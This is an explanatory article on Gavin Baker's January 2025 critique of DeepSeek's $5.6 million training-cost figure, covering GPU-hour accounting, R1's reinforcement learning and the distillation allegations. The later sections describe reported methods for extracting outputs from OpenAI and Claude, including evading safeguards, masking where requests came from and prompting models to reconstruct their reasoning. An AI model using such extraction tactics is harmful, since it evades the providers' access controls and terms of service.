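# Gavin Baker's January 2025 analysis of DeepSeek's cost claims

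## DeepSeek's releases, the market fall and what Baker posted

On 27 January 2025 the American technology investor Gavin Baker posted an analysis on the social network X of R1, a new AI model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Investors were selling technology shares heavily that day, amid reports that DeepSeek had matched the best American AI for about $6 million. Baker accepted that R1 was a good model and cheap to run. But he argued that the $6 million figure was misleading about the cost of developing such a model, and that DeepSeek had probably relied on models built by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT.

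Baker is managing partner and chief investment officer of Atreides Management, a hedge fund in Boston. McKenna (2025) gave those titles when quoting him in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, an article for the business magazine Fortune. The article did not report what stakes in AI companies the fund held, so readers could not tell from it whether Baker stood to gain from his view.

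### Training, inference and the two models

Developers train a language model by running a very large amount of text through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts that text well. This produces a base model, which further training shapes for particular behaviour, such as holding a conversation. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A developer pays once to train each version but pays for inference with every request, so a model can be cheap to train and expensive to use, or the reverse.

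Training is usually priced in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip (a graphics processing unit, or GPU) working for one hour, so a thousand chips running for a day use 24,000 GPU-hours. Multiplying that total by an hourly rental price gives a cost in dollars. DeepSeek calculated the cost of its final training run this way, the run that produces the released model. Before that run, engineers try out many designs, partly through ablation experiments, in which they remove or change one element to see what it contributes. Much of Baker's objection concerned this earlier work.

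DeepSeek's V3 is a conventional chatbot model. R1, like OpenAI's o1, is a reasoning model. It writes out a long chain of working before it answers, which helps with mathematics, logic and code. DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base model, a method that scores the model's attempts at problems and makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The research group Epoch AI explained that this works much better on a base model that is already strong, because a weak model hardly ever reaches a right answer at the start, so there is very little success to reward. R1's quality therefore owed a good deal to the work DeepSeek had already put into V3 and its predecessors.

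### From V3 to the sell-off

DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024. Fortune (2025) later described it as equivalent to OpenAI's GPT-4o on many benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. In V3's technical paper, DeepSeek reported that the final training run took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, or $5.6 million at rental prices. The press and social media soon rounded this to $6 million. R1 followed on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. That same week, Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build AI infrastructure in the United States. By 27 January, DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

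Over the preceding weekend, posts claiming that DeepSeek had recreated OpenAI's abilities for $6 million went viral. Before trading began on Monday 27 January, Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, would probably open more than 10% down, a loss of about $350 billion. Its shares closed 17% lower. The investors' site Stocktwits reported that the company lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss on record and more than double the previous record of $279 billion. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell 3.1%. In its report on the wider rout, Fortune (2025) gave losses of over 19% for the chipmaker Broadcom and nearly 8% for ASML, the Dutch supplier of chipmaking equipment. Some power companies with business tied to data centres fell further than Nvidia. *Why DeepSeek changes the AI game, but doesn’t break it* (2025), an article from the Bitcoin-mining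 news outlet Blockspace, reported falls of roughly 30% for Vistra and more than 20% for Constellation Energy.

Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, gave the usual explanation for the market fall. Nvidia's chips are among the biggest costs of developing advanced AI, and if DeepSeek could train a competitive model with a fraction of the usual number, investors had reason to doubt their forecasts of future chip sales. They could also compare DeepSeek's claimed cost with the more than $100 million that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said it cost to train GPT-4.

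The dates fit this explanation badly, because DeepSeek's cost figure had been public for a month and R1 for a week. Timothy Lee raised the delay after R1's release as an objection in Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock*. He added that DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia chips, so its success was not obviously bad news for Nvidia. Other observers pointed to a long blog post that Jeffrey Emanuel, a software entrepreneur, had just published on the case for betting against Nvidia's shares. According to *I was wondering how the big Nvidia short happened*, a thread on a semiconductor forum, the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine noted online talk that Emanuel's post had been an important catalyst. Lee's point about the delay counts against the idea that investors were responding to new technical facts. It has less force if they had overlooked the facts until the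 app's success, the viral posts and perhaps Emanuel's essay drew their attention.

### The post of 27 January

Press accounts quote parts of Baker's post. McKenna's article includes the opening lines, which break off mid-sentence, and a few later remarks. Blockspace printed the longest continuous passage but changed Baker's $6 million to the more exact $5.6 million. McKenna paraphrases Baker's point about export controls.

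Baker opened by writing that R1 "is real with important nuances". To him, the most important point was that R1 was cheaper and more efficient to run than o1, and he explicitly ranked this above the $6 million training figure. He wrote that R1 cost 93% less to use than o1 through each company's API, the paid interface developers use to send requests to its models, and that people could run R1 locally on a high-end workstation.

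Baker's discount of 93% means about a fourteenth of the price. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* reported a wider gap, with some services offering R1 at about a thirtieth of what OpenAI charged for o1. Both comparisons are of prices, which reflect any profit or subsidy, so neither establishes how much less computing R1 needs. The remark about workstations most easily fits the smaller, less capable versions that DeepSeek released for personal computers. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters, too many for most workstations to hold in memory.

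Baker was much harsher about the training figure, calling it "*deeply* misleading". He cited DeepSeek's own paper, which said the figure excluded earlier research and ablation experiments. He responded with an old joke about Lincoln's assassination: "Other than that Mrs. Lincoln, how was the play?" Baker wrote that a lab could train a model of R1's quality with a $6 million run if it had already spent "hundreds of millions of dollars on prior research" and had access to much larger clusters of chips. In his view, an equally smart team could not get the same result starting from scratch with 2,000 GPUs and $6 million.

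Anyone could check Baker's point about the exclusion in DeepSeek's paper, and an example of the excluded work was already public. In its June 2024 paper on V2, the predecessor of V3, DeepSeek reported ablation experiments on attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the words of a text to one another. V3 uses the design that came out of that work. But the figure of hundreds of millions of dollars was Baker's own estimate, and neither McKenna nor Blockspace quoted any calculation behind it.

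His evidence on chips was also mixed. DeepSeek had reported using 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip with slower links between chips, made to comply with US export rules. Baker wrote that the company "obviously" had far more than that, and cited an earlier DeepSeek paper that mentioned a cluster of 10,000 A100s. Kahn reported that DeepSeek had openly said it had 10,000 of these older Nvidia chips, obtained before the export controls. The cluster is good evidence that DeepSeek had much more computing power than the final training run required, but it isn't evidence of how many H800s the company owned.

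Baker also wrote as if $6 million were the cost of R1, but DeepSeek had published that figure for V3. McKenna made the same mistake. The error does not weaken Baker's case, because the reinforcement learning that turned V3's base model into R1 cost extra.

Baker then turned to distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. He thought it "unlikely they could have trained this without unhindered access to GPT-4o and o1", though the press accounts quoted no evidence from him for this. The United States was restricting the chips that Chinese companies could buy, and letting those companies use the leading American models seemed to him to defeat the purpose.

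### How the post spread, and what it competed with

Elon Musk, who owns X, replied to Baker, "Interesting analysis. Best I've seen." McKenna reported the exchange that evening. Musk had an interest in the argument that large clusters still mattered, because his company xAI competed with both OpenAI and DeepSeek and had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s. He also endorsed a different account the same day. Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the AI data company Scale AI, had told CNBC that DeepSeek held about 50,000 H100s, which it could not discuss because of the export controls, and Musk replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview. Wang alleged that DeepSeek was hiding chips, whereas Baker's central point relied on something DeepSeek had disclosed.

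Barron's quoted Baker within hours, in a column on the afternoon of 27 January that a blog reposted the next day as *It is 'categorically false that China duplicated OpenAI for $5 million'* (2025). The quotation in the title is from Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, who had cited the same disclosure and reached much the same conclusion. Barron's paraphrased Baker as saying that the way people used the $6 million figure was misleading, which fits his reliance on DeepSeek's paper. Musk praised Baker again in the week after xAI released its Grok 3 model, as 許 reported for the Taiwanese financial site Anue, this time for a separate post arguing that advanced models without unique and valuable data were fast losing their worth.

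Baker's reading of the $6 million figure was one of several incompatible ones that week. Some took it as the new price of advanced AI, as in Sherwood News' headline *DeepSeek’s $6 million AI model just blew a $1 trillion hole*. Others thought DeepSeek was lying. The entrepreneur Neal Khosla called the company a Chinese state operation that was faking its costs to make American AI unprofitable, and Ted Mortonson, a technology strategist at the investment bank Baird, doubted that it could have built its model with H800s. Neither Khosla nor Wang produced evidence for his accusation. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (April 2025) reported no technical evidence that DeepSeek had evaded export controls. According to the paper's calculations, DeepSeek's methods could achieve the reported efficiency on the H800s it named, though the paper could not confirm that it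 had used them. Baker and Rasgon, and a few days later the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, treated the figure as a partial cost that people had mistaken for the total. Barron's objected to comparing the estimated cost of one run with everything American companies were spending on AI infrastructure. Baker shared the accusers' suspicion that DeepSeek had more chips than it had reported using, but his argument about cost would hold even if every number in the company's paper were correct.

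## What the $5.6 million training figure covers

Baker based his case against the $6 million figure on a short passage near the start of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The report lists the GPU-hours for each stage of V3's final training run and multiplies them by an assumed rent of $2 an hour per H800.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
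| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, makes up over 95% of the total. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and needed about 180,000 GPU-hours for each trillion. It then trained the model to handle inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Post-training turned the result into a usable chatbot. The three stages took 2,788,000 GPU-hours in total, or about 57 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s.

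The $5.576 million figure is an estimate of what V3's training run would cost at an assumed rental rate of $2 an hour per chip, not a sum DeepSeek paid. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday* (2025) that the company trained V3 on its own cluster, which cost far more to build. At $25,000 a chip, a price he quoted for the H100, 2,048 chips would cost about $51 million. Rent is still a sensible way to price a single job, because the same chips can do other work before and after it. At $3 an hour, however, the same run would cost $8.4 million.

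### The exclusion and Baker's estimate

Immediately after giving the total, DeepSeek wrote that it covered "only the official training" of V3 and excluded the costs of "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data".

The rest of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes some of that excluded work. DeepSeek ran ablation experiments on training the model to predict several tokens at once, on its method for spreading work evenly across parts of the model, and on using lower-precision arithmetic to save time and memory. SemiAnalysis wrote that the attention design alone, which V3 carried over from V2, took a team several months. DeepSeek also used the outputs of an early R1-series model to improve V3's reasoning in post-training. The 5,000 GPU-hours counted for post-training are almost certainly too few to include the compute used to make that R1-series model.

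Baker went beyond this disclosure by saying that the earlier research cost hundreds of millions of dollars. He also argued that only a lab that had done such research and had much larger clusters could produce such a model in a $6 million run.

A lab needs a larger cluster than the 2,048 chips used for the training run because it uses most of its chips for experiments, many of which fail, and for serving users. DeepSeek reported that V3's run had no irrecoverable failures and that it never had to go back to an earlier version of the model, so the $5.576 million is the cost of a successful run. A team that had not tested the components on smaller models could hardly count on the same result.

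Baker's claim about what is possible fits DeepSeek better than the labs that followed it. DeepSeek published its methods, so another lab could adopt them without paying to repeat all the experiments. SemiAnalysis expected Western labs to copy the improvements almost immediately. A lab that did so would still need skilled engineers and would still make mistakes, but it could spend much less on research than DeepSeek did.

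### What R1 added

The $5.576 million was for V3, so it left out the further training that produced R1. In January 2025, nobody outside DeepSeek knew how much that training had cost.

DeepSeek disclosed that cost in September 2025, when *Nature* published its peer-reviewed paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The breakdown is in the supplement to the paper's preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek first used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. Training R1 itself took about 80 hours on the same number of chips. Creating example answers for the model to learn from took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total was 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same rate of $2 per GPU-hour.

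Some news reports then mistook the cost of this one stage for the whole cost, as others had done with V3's run in January. Reuters, in *DeepSeek's Hit AI Model Cost Much Less to Train than Reported* (2025), compared the $294,000 with the much higher figures reported for American rivals. The German technology site Heise, in *Deepseek-R1*, called the figure significantly lower than previous estimates. But the $294,000 covered only turning V3's base model into a reasoning model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* correctly explained that this was in addition to the roughly $6 million for the base model.

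Adding the cost of R1's training stage to that of the base model gives about $5.9 million. The popular figure of "$6 million for R1" was therefore nearly correct for the final computations, though only by coincidence. It was wrong as the cost of developing R1, because DeepSeek had again left out earlier work, including its first trials of these methods on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, using A100 chips.

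The disclosure also made it possible to check two guesses from January. Epoch AI had estimated that R1's training stage cost about $1 million, roughly three times the reported figure. Its method was less accurate than that result suggests. Without published numbers, it had assumed that the model produced about 65,000 answers per training step, but DeepSeek later reported 512. Other errors must have largely offset this one, most likely because the chips ran far less efficiently than Epoch AI had assumed. SemiAnalysis had suspected that DeepSeek had not disclosed how much computing R1 used because the amount would show that it had more chips than it admitted. If the September figures are accurate, that suspicion was wrong, since R1 needed only a quarter as many chips as V3.

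### Whether DeepSeek understated the run

None of this matters much if the GPU-hours are false. Epoch AI checked them against V3's published design and found them plausible. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it consists of many specialised parts and uses only a few of them for each token. Of its 671 billion parameters, 37 billion are active at a time. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations for each active parameter and each token:

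6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

An H800 can perform about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision DeepSeek used. Pre-training took about 55 days on 2,048 of these chips and required only about 23% of their theoretical output.

Epoch AI thought this rate unspectacular, and was more puzzled by how much the run had cost than by how little. It attributed the cost to communication between chips, which must constantly exchange data because the specialised parts of V3 sit on different chips. Epoch AI estimated that one portion of this traffic would have taken over 11 days on the slower of the cluster's two kinds of link, and that all of it could have taken longer than the whole run. DeepSeek got round the problem by sending data while the chips were calculating and by keeping more of the traffic on the faster links.

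The calculation shows that DeepSeek could have trained V3 for the stated amount, but not that it did. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei took the figure at face value, though he noted that outsiders can verify the model's size but not how many tokens DeepSeek trained it on. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the competing Claude models, so he had little reason to flatter DeepSeek.

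Wang's figure of 50,000 secret H100s may have come from a broader statement. In November 2024, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis had posted that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 "Hopper" GPUs. Hopper is Nvidia's name for a generation of chips that includes the H100 and two versions designed to comply with the export rules, the H800 and the H20. Amodei admitted that he too had said "50,000 H100's" in interviews after misunderstanding the reports, and he corrected himself. Wang may have made the same mistake, or he may have had other information.

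Wang could still be partly right. On 31 January, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and had ordered many more H20s. As Amodei observed, H100s have never been legal to export to China, so any that DeepSeek had were probably smuggled. He also noted that Nvidia had described DeepSeek's work as fully compliant with the export controls. SemiAnalysis did not publish the evidence for its H100 count, and the matter remained unsettled.

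Even if DeepSeek had secretly used H100s, the cost of V3's training run would have changed little. The H800 has slower links than the H100 but calculates as fast, so a run on H100s would have needed a similar number of GPU-hours or somewhat fewer. The technology analyst Ben Thompson also argued that V3's design made sense only for a company restricted to H800s. With H100s, he thought, DeepSeek would have used a bigger cluster and avoided much of the work of getting around slow links. His argument is good evidence that V3 was trained on H800s, but it does not rule out that DeepSeek had H100s for other work.

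Baker's reading of the cost doesn't depend on how this dispute ends. Even Epoch AI, which defended DeepSeek's numbers most thoroughly, said they left out staff, overheads and the computing cost of experiments.

### How much DeepSeek had already spent

Baker's "hundreds of millions" is harder to check, because DeepSeek has disclosed far less about its budget than about its training runs. SemiAnalysis, which gave the most detailed outside estimate, put total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. It was confident that more than $500 million had gone on GPUs. It based the wider count of about 50,000 Hopper chips on its own model of the chip market, which the article did not explain.

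Those sums also cover much more than V3 research. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that founded and financed it, and the two used them for trading, serving users and training. Some of the H20s were still on order. The servers would also remain useful for years after V3, so charging their full price to one model would overstate its cost.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimated DeepSeek's yearly spending instead. He thought computing alone cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and he counted 139 technical authors on the V3 paper, whose pay he put at easily over $10 million. He concluded that a year of operations probably cost closer to $500 million than to $5.5 million, and perhaps even more than $1 billion. His calculation was rough, and he acknowledged that DeepSeek might not bear all the costs itself. The technology writer Nabeel Qureshi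 put the pay of roughly the same group of authors at over $50 million. The difference is small compared with the cost of computing, but it suggests how rough these estimates are.

A simpler calculation counts only the 10,000 H800s in SemiAnalysis's estimate. At DeepSeek's own rate of $2 per chip-hour, running them continuously would cost $175 million a year. High-Flyer set up DeepSeek as a separate company in May 2023, about 19 months before the release of V3. If DeepSeek had owned all 10,000 chips from the start and used them only for research, the cost over that period would have been about $280 million. It probably did neither, so the true figure for these chips should be lower. But the 10,000 older A100s, the staff and any H100s would add to the total.

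Baker's amount is therefore plausible, and probably the right order of magnitude if "prior research" includes everything DeepSeek and High-Flyer had learned about training models. Counting only the experiments that led directly to V3 might give a total well under $100 million. Public records don't show which estimate is closer. Even at the low end, the research would have cost several times as much as the final run, which is enough to support Baker's claim that the $6 million figure is misleading.

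### Comparing DeepSeek with American labs

The comparisons that caused the most alarm compared the cost of DeepSeek's final training run with much broader or vaguer American figures. McKenna, for example, wrote that R1 had cost 3% to 5% of what OpenAI reportedly spent on o1, which implies $120 million to $200 million for o1. OpenAI had not published a breakdown like DeepSeek's, so readers could not tell whether the two figures covered the same work.

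Amodei offered a closer comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model that he said cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, V3's training run cost about a ninth to a quarter as much. Anthropic trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before Amodei's January 2025 essay, and DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024. Amodei still considered Sonnet clearly better at some important tasks, such as practical programming.

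He then estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should have been three to four times cheaper to train by January 2025. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by a margin equivalent to another factor of two in cost, so a training run eight times cheaper would have been normal progress. He therefore considered V3 "on-trend at best".

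The argument is persuasive about the size of the saving, but Amodei supplied most of the numbers himself. He would not give Sonnet's exact cost, and the factor of two was his judgement of a competitor's product. He was also arguing for tighter export controls, and that case would have looked weaker if DeepSeek had made an extraordinary breakthrough with restricted chips.

The same rate of decline makes the popular comparison with GPT-4 less startling. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 21 months before V3. If costs fall fourfold each year, a model that cost $100 million when GPT-4 was released would cost about $9 million when V3 was. V3 was still cheaper than that, and better than the original GPT-4, but the gap is much smaller than the one between $100 million and $6 million.

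Comparing whole budgets gives a less certain answer. Amodei valued the reported 50,000 Hopper chips at about $1 billion and guessed that the major American AI companies had two to three times as many. He concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from theirs. Lambert estimated that DeepSeek spent $500 million to $1 billion a year, while American technology companies were spending close to $10 billion or more on AI, ten to twenty times as much. The two comparisons differ partly because Lambert's includes technology giants, whose AI budgets cover data centres for hundreds of millions of customers that a small research lab doesn't need. Amodei's estimate is the better guide to research capacity, but it depends on SemiAnalysis's chip count, so it can't independently support that count.

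The low cost of the final run is still an achievement, and Baker did not deny it. Epoch AI compared V3 with Llama 3 70B, Meta's openly available model, which took about twice as much computing to train and scored significantly worse. It attributed the difference mainly to V3's better design. The 23% rate supports this, since DeepSeek evidently saved money by needing fewer operations rather than by getting an unusual amount of work out of each chip. Amodei also called DeepSeek's engineering innovations genuine and impressive. Epoch AI nevertheless guessed that the company was about six months behind the leading American labs in efficiency. Those labs published much less about their methods, so DeepSeek's paper gave many outsiders their first detailed look at how cheap a final run had become.

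All these comparisons leave out anything DeepSeek may have saved by training on the outputs of American models. Amodei took no position on whether it did so.

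## Whether R1 depended on OpenAI's models

Baker thought it "unlikely" that DeepSeek could have trained R1 "without unhindered access to GPT-4o and o1". This claim would be wrong if DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models but could have trained R1 without them. Baker also concluded from the claim that limiting chip sales achieves little if a company can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers.

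### How distillation works

To distil a model, a developer sends a large set of prompts, such as mathematics problems or coding tasks, to a stronger model, the teacher. The developer discards the bad answers and trains a weaker model, the student, to predict the rest word by word. This requires only the teacher's outputs, not its parameters. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, and the developer can use those grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

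Distillation is common and usually legitimate. Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, explained that companies often use it to make small models for devices such as phones. But OpenAI's terms of service forbid customers from using it to build a rival model.

A model can also pick up ChatGPT's answers without anyone intending it, because people have posted so many of them online. DeepSeek wrote in *DeepSeek-R1* that it had trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but acknowledged that some pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models and that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. It denied deliberately adding OpenAI-generated text in the final phase of pre-training.

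Stray text of this kind could explain why V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT, a popular piece of evidence against DeepSeek. A model trained on many pages where a chatbot introduces itself as ChatGPT may well do the same, whether or not its developer collected those answers on purpose. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, told a congressional committee that V3's behavior showed how substantial the distillation had been. Mahmood (2026) did not consider this other explanation in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*.

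DeepSeek also openly used R1 as a teacher for distillation, training several smaller models on its outputs and releasing them. These are the "distilled" versions of R1 that people run on personal computers. They show that distillation can pass on reasoning ability when the developer has the teacher's full working, but they are not evidence that DeepSeek copied from OpenAI.

### The allegations

Two days after Baker's post, Nolan reported that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" of distillation by DeepSeek. Sacks did not describe the evidence. OpenAI told Fortune that Chinese companies were constantly trying to distil American models, but declined to give details about DeepSeek. Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating. Some later accounts described this investigation as a finding. For example,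 FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, says OpenAI and Microsoft had claimed that DeepSeek partly trained R1 on ChatGPT.

The most direct official finding about R1 came in April 2025, when the House select committee on competition with China concluded that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create the model. OpenAI had told the committee that DeepSeek employees got round its safeguards to extract reasoning and used its models to grade answers and filter training data. It also reported similarities between R1's phrasing and that of its own models. The allegations are specific, and OpenAI could inspect its own records, but it was also a competitor with an interest in the outcome. Mahmood wrote that independent reporting had corroborated the committee's conclusion, but one of the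 two articles he cited, Nolan's, reported little more than Sacks's assertion and OpenAI's refusal to elaborate.

OpenAI made further allegations in a memo to the same committee on 12 February 2026. According to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, the company had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees reach its models through third-party services that hid the source of the requests. OpenAI also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically for distillation. The memo is better evidence of deliberate copying than anything public in January 2025, but it mainly concerns later models. The Taipei Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report, said the purpose was to train the next generation after R1.

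Anthropic published its own findings eleven days later in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek and said that request metadata had led it to specific researchers there. Some prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces training material for a reasoning model. Others had Claude grade answers against set criteria. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese labs, and MiniMax for over 13 million. DeepSeek's total is still not trivial compared with the roughly 800,000 examples it used in R1's main round of training on written answers. But Anthropic gave no dates for DeepSeek's activity and did not connect it to R1, and its evidence concerned Claude, not the OpenAI models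 that Baker had named.

The US government then adopted the accusation more broadly. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop.

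The advisory covers activity since late 2024, a period that includes V3's final training run and at least part of the work on R1. Blackwood (2026), in *US agencies accuse six Chinese AI firms*, reported that DeepSeek had targeted Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, but did not link any particular data to V3 or R1. The agencies also objected that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure excludes the cost of data obtained through distillation. The omission matters only if DeepSeek used such data for V3, which is disputed.

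China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. It also defended distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

### How R1-Zero learned to reason

The best evidence against Baker's claim is R1-Zero, the experimental model DeepSeek trained before R1. Guo and colleagues started with V3-Base and gave it no worked examples. They instructed it only to write a reasoning process and then an answer, each inside its own tags. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and a program checked each final answer against the known solution or ran the code against tests. The model was rewarded for correct answers and for following the format.

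The training method compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. No other AI model supplies or judges the reasoning, so this process does not need o1.

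R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. The score reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each question. The model's answers also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from V3-Base, first trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, and then alternated reinforcement learning with training on more written examples. Both sets of examples could have included answers copied from OpenAI's models. The published scores show how much R1 improved on R1-Zero.

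| Test | R1-Zero | V3-Base after starter examples | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 87.6% |

In mathematics, R1 scored only about two points higher than R1-Zero, and training on the starter examples alone produced a much lower score. R1 gained far more in following instructions and giving answers people prefer, and it also improved a good deal at programming. If DeepSeek did use OpenAI's outputs in these stages, they probably improved R1 as a product more than they improved its mathematical reasoning.

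DeepSeek's account of R1's reasoning data does not include OpenAI's outputs. It wrote in *DeepSeek-R1* that the starter examples came from R1-Zero's correct answers, which human annotators and V3 rewrote in a more natural style. About 600,000 later reasoning examples came from an intermediate version of R1. Citing the same paper, Mahmood estimated that DeepSeek researchers had probably created "a few thousand data samples" in their original attacks on American models. The paper mentions thousands of starter examples, but DeepSeek attributed them to its own model.

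Outsiders cannot fully check this account because DeepSeek has not published its training data. When referees for *Nature* asked about the OpenAI allegations, DeepSeek's researchers replied that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, Scientific American reported. They repeated that V3-Base had been trained on AI-generated text from the web. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the rebuttal as convincing as any publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees, said he could not be 100% sure, but thought other labs' replications showed that DeepSeek's method probably worked without OpenAI's examples.

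The reply was also limited to reasoning examples, so it was not a complete denial. R1's training included about 200,000 other examples, for tasks such as writing and translation, and DeepSeek took some of these from V3's post-training data.

OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from users, which made the model harder to copy. DeepSeek could not save that reasoning and train on it, as it did with R1's when making the smaller models. Nolan noted that o1's visible step-by-step answers might still have been enough to help train a rival. The prompts that Anthropic described, which ask a model to reconstruct the reasoning behind an answer, are another way to get reasoning to train on.

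DeepSeek may not have needed to see o1's reasoning to rediscover the method. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argued that OpenAI probably achieved its breakthrough with o1 quite simply, by rewarding a strong base model for right answers to hard problems and giving it room to write out its thinking. A speaker on ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, described an early replication at Berkeley in which several reinforcement learning algorithms worked and a stronger base model helped. DeepSeek may still have owed something to o1, whose release showed competitors that reasoning models were worth pursuing, but it could have learned that from the announcement.

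### Use, intent and necessity

V3-Base almost certainly learned from some OpenAI output, since DeepSeek reported finding such text in its web data. It is plausible, perhaps likely, that DeepSeek also deliberately collected OpenAI's answers for R1, but this is unproven. OpenAI's statements to the House committee suggest it did, and the 2026 disclosures make it easier to believe that DeepSeek was already doing this in 2024. But the most detailed public evidence concerns later models, and DeepSeek denies copying reasoning examples for R1.

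Neither kind of use would show that DeepSeek needed OpenAI's models. Testing that would require an ablation experiment, in which R1 was trained without their outputs to see whether it came out much worse. R1-Zero comes close to an ablation of worked reasoning examples, and it scored nearly as well as R1 in mathematics. The test is imperfect because V3-Base's training data still contained stray OpenAI text, and DeepSeek acknowledged that the mathematics and code in its web data had exposed the model to a great deal of written reasoning.

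That stray text gives Baker's claim little support. It was on the public web, where any lab could collect it, so DeepSeek could still have collected it without access to GPT-4o and o1. Little of it can have come from o1, because OpenAI first released o1 in preview in September 2024, about three months before DeepSeek released V3.

The weaker claim that OpenAI's outputs saved DeepSeek time and money is easier to defend, but nobody has published a measurement of the saving. Mahmood argued that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones so consistently that distillation is the natural explanation. The gap could also stay steady because Chinese developers adopt published methods or have fewer chips. Mahmood conceded that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI. On the public evidence, Baker was too confident in calling R1 unlikely without OpenAI's models,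 especially regarding its mathematical reasoning.

### Copying and export controls

Baker's policy point could hold even if R1 did not depend on OpenAI's models. If Chinese companies can cheaply copy some of what American models do, chip controls protect less of the American lead than their supporters hope. But a company that distils still needs chips to train its own model and run it for users. Collecting a few hundred thousand answers from another model would not have replaced V3's pre-training, which took nearly all the computing in its final training run.

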